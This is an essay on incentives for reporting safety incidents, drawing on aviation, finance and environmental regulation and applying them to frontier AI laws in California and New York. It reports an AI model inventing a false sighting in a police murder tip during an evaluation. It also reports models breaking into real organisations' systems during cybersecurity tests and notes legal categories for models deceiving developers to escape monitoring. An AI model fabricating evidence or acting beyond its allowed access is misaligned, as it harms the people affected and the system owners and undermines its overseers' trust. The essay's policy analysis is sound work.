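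It can be hard to tell why safety reports have fallen. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's reporting programme for charter companies, they fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that companies may have become safer, that winter weather may have raised the January figure, or that fewer people may have taken part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the year's decline encouraging but planned to watch for "reporting fatigue".

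Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that US companies with more reports to their internal hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A regulator that treated a high number of reports as a sign of danger could therefore punish the better companies. But companies with active hotlines may also be better managed in other ways, which could help explain the result.

Reports do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had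 the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, whereas a company also fears lawsuits. Suppose a developer could review its old test records for $1 million. The records have a 20 percent chance of containing signs of a serious flaw, which would cost $3 million to fix. If left unfixed, the flaw would have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $100 million. On average, the review and any repair would cost $1.6 million, while skipping the review would cost $2 million, so the developer would review the records.

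Suppose finding the flaw would also give customers who had already suffered small losses the evidence to sue, which would cost the developer $5 million. Looking would then cost the developer $2.6 million on average, and it would do better not to look.

| Arrangement | Average cost of looking | Average cost of not looking | Does the developer look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot use the findings in court | $1.6 million | $2 million | Yes |
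| Customers can use the findings | $2.6 million | $2 million | No |
| Customers can use the findings, but damages double if the developer had not looked | $2.6 million | $4 million | Yes |

The first arrangement encourages the company to look, but it may leave injured customers unable to prove their case. The third keeps customers' rights intact, but it works only if a court can tell whether the company looked properly, and only for accidents small enough that the company could pay double. For a catastrophe, a government would need a penalty that applied earlier, such as a fine for not keeping or reviewing test records.

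As a compromise, US aviation law bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in lawsuits for damages but lets victims use the facts its investigators collect. The law on airlines' own safety reports is less settled. A federal court gave American Airlines' reports limited protection from victims' lawyers after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but another court refused to give Comair's reports the same protection after a 2006 crash in Kentucky.

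Disclosing errors does not always lead to more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain all the decline. A hospital can afford to compensate one patient, but a developer that admitted to a flaw affecting millions of users could face claims from all of them.

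The Environmental Protection Agency uses lighter penalties to encourage disclosure. A company that finds a violation through a regular audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid most of the fine, though it must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their environmental performance, but these facilities had chosen to report, so they may already have been trying harder than others. As with near misses, lighter penalties may not be enough if the regulator rarely discovers what companies hide.

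### Copying the pilots' system for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report accidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed information would receive it from the others. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models, would go only to governments. These terms give developers a reason to join, but a company could still report its harmless incidents and leave out the embarrassing ones.

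Anonymity would also be much harder to preserve than in aviation, where a report about a confused pilot at a busy airport could come from thousands of people. Only a few companies could be the source of a report that a leading model had broken out of its test system, and their rivals might easily guess which one it was.

AI engineers also have no licence to lose, so a regulator can't encourage them to report by promising not to suspend one. They have more to fear from their employer than from the government. An AI version of NASA's programme would therefore need to protect their jobs, and would probably work better if it accepted reports directly from staff as well as from companies.

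### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows only 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They define four kinds of incident in the same way:

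- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

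Only the last can cover a near miss. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, neither law would require the developer to report the theft.

The reporting deadlines also give companies little reason to look for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. But unlike the pilots' deadline, neither starts when the developer should have noticed a problem.

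Both states keep incident reports out of public records. Neither promises a lower penalty for prompt reporting or stops victims from seeking the developer's own records in a lawsuit. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that New York's governor tried to "dampen the sting of liability" by letting a company argue that others were responsible for an incident. This defense may make reporting less frightening, but it would help a company that had hidden the incident just as much.

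New York could still improve its rules without a new law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the state's new AI office can consider more reporting requirements, which might include near misses.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in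 forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police said the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was two months and called it "unacceptable". Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published the case with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could monitor them reliably.

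The tip did little harm, but a developer should want to know when its model invents evidence for the police. The tip fits none of the four kinds of incident in California's law, so Anthropic apparently had no duty to report it there. New York's law had not taken effect, and the tip would not have met its definition either. Even if the tip had counted as an incident, California's deadline would have started only when Anthropic found it, so the delay of weeks before then would not have broken the rule.

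Telling the public brought Anthropic bad headlines and a complaint from the police. A developer that never checked its records would have avoided both and faced no legal penalty. The current rules therefore favour the less careful company in cases like this, although customers and staff may trust a developer more for admitting its mistakes.

Pressure from other companies seems to have worked better than the law. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review found break-ins at three organisations, and Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months before it began looking. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own problems, as Kolt and colleagues would hope. A law could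 make such reviews routine by requiring developers to check their test records every month and fining them if they skip a review, but not for problems they find and promptly report.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger can lose shares as well as a salary, and staff at AI developers often hold shares worth far more than their yearly pay. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry.

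California now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their managers about a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and usually tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

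The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on a data centre and notices that someone has copied the model weights might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation, but some serious dangers are not illegal. The protections also do not cover someone who goes to a newspaper.

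New York's original law protected contractors as well as employees, but Cooley reports that the final version has no whistleblower section. An engineer in New York may therefore have to rely on more general employment laws.

Besides limiting what whistleblowers lose by reporting, a regulator can offer them a financial award. Since 2011, the SEC has paid people 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. By September 2024, it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

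Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so money may not explain the whole gap.

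There is also some evidence that awards deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies first exposed to paid whistleblowers by the SEC's programme with companies already exposed through state laws. They estimated in 2022 that the programme had reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. This is better evidence than the number of tips, but researchers can count only frauds that somebody discovered.

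Brundage thinks awards could also work for AI safety, but funding them would require much larger fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would produce an award of at most $300,000 under the SEC's formula, and the SEC pays nothing unless total penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer with $5 million in shares would have little reason to risk reporting a violation for that amount. A European fine of 3 percent of a large developer's revenue could fund a much bigger award, but the European Union does not pay people who report violations of its AI Act, though it does protect them. Neither California nor New York offers awards.

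### Making managers repay their bonuses

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make bankers wait for their bonuses and repay them if their decisions went wrong. Britain required senior managers at large banks to wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, and let banks recover money already paid. In 2025, it cut the wait to four years to make London more competitive.

The threat of taking back a bonus works less well for rare disasters. Suppose an AI executive will earn a $10 million bonus for releasing a model on time, or $8 million for releasing it late. If releasing on time has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster while the company can still take the bonus back, the threat costs the executive only $200,000 on average. Releasing late costs $2 million, so the executive will release on time. But if the company could also take back the bonus for hiding a near miss,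 and half of hidden near misses were discovered, hiding one would cost the executive $5 million on average.

Owning shares doesn't solve the problem either. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives had incentives closely matched to shareholders' interests did no better in the financial crisis than other banks, and possibly worse. Shareholders, too, gain from risks when outsiders bear much of the loss.

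Even if a company can recover their pay, executives may find other harmful ways to meet their targets. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that US companies manipulated their accounting less after adopting rules to recover pay based on misstated accounts, but cut useful spending, such as research, to meet profit targets instead. Since 2023, companies listed on US exchanges have had to recover executives' bonuses that were based on wrong financial results. The rule covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but it does not apply to a false safety report unless the accounts were wrong too.

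A safety bonus also needs a good measure of safety. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, still called the year its best ever for safety on some measures and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis. After criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to the victims' families.

### Making one person responsible

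When a large bank breaks the law, its shareholders usually pay the fine, and regulators often struggle to show which executive was at fault. Since 2016, British banks have had to give each senior manager a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who might otherwise be safer not knowing about a problem therefore has a reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers.

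In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, a large majority of the firms surveyed said the system had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, since firms were unlikely to tell their regulator otherwise, and the rules took effect at every bank on the same day, which left no banks outside the system for comparison. Regulators have also fined few managers under the system. In 2023, they fined TSB's former chief information officer about £82,000 for failing to properly oversee a supplier before a computer failure that locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had to pay almost £49 million.

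In the most prominent case, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried in 2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him about £642,000 and Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus, but he kept his job. The case showed other executives that they could lose money for trying to identify a whistleblower but might keep their jobs.

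AI laws have taken little from this system. New York's original law required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The final version requires developers to name three people whom officials can contact, but it does not make those people answerable for safety. The European Union's code of practice goes somewhat further, requiring companies that sign it to assign responsibility for managing serious risks and give staff suitable incentives not to take excessive risks. It does not require companies to defer or recover pay.

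In 2024, Microsoft, one of the large AI developers, began basing a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity, a related danger. It did so after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through its systems. An AI developer could do the same for catastrophic risk, with independent directors judging whether executives had found and fixed problems. The directors could also hear directly from the staff who test the models, so that they don't rely only on the executives' own account.
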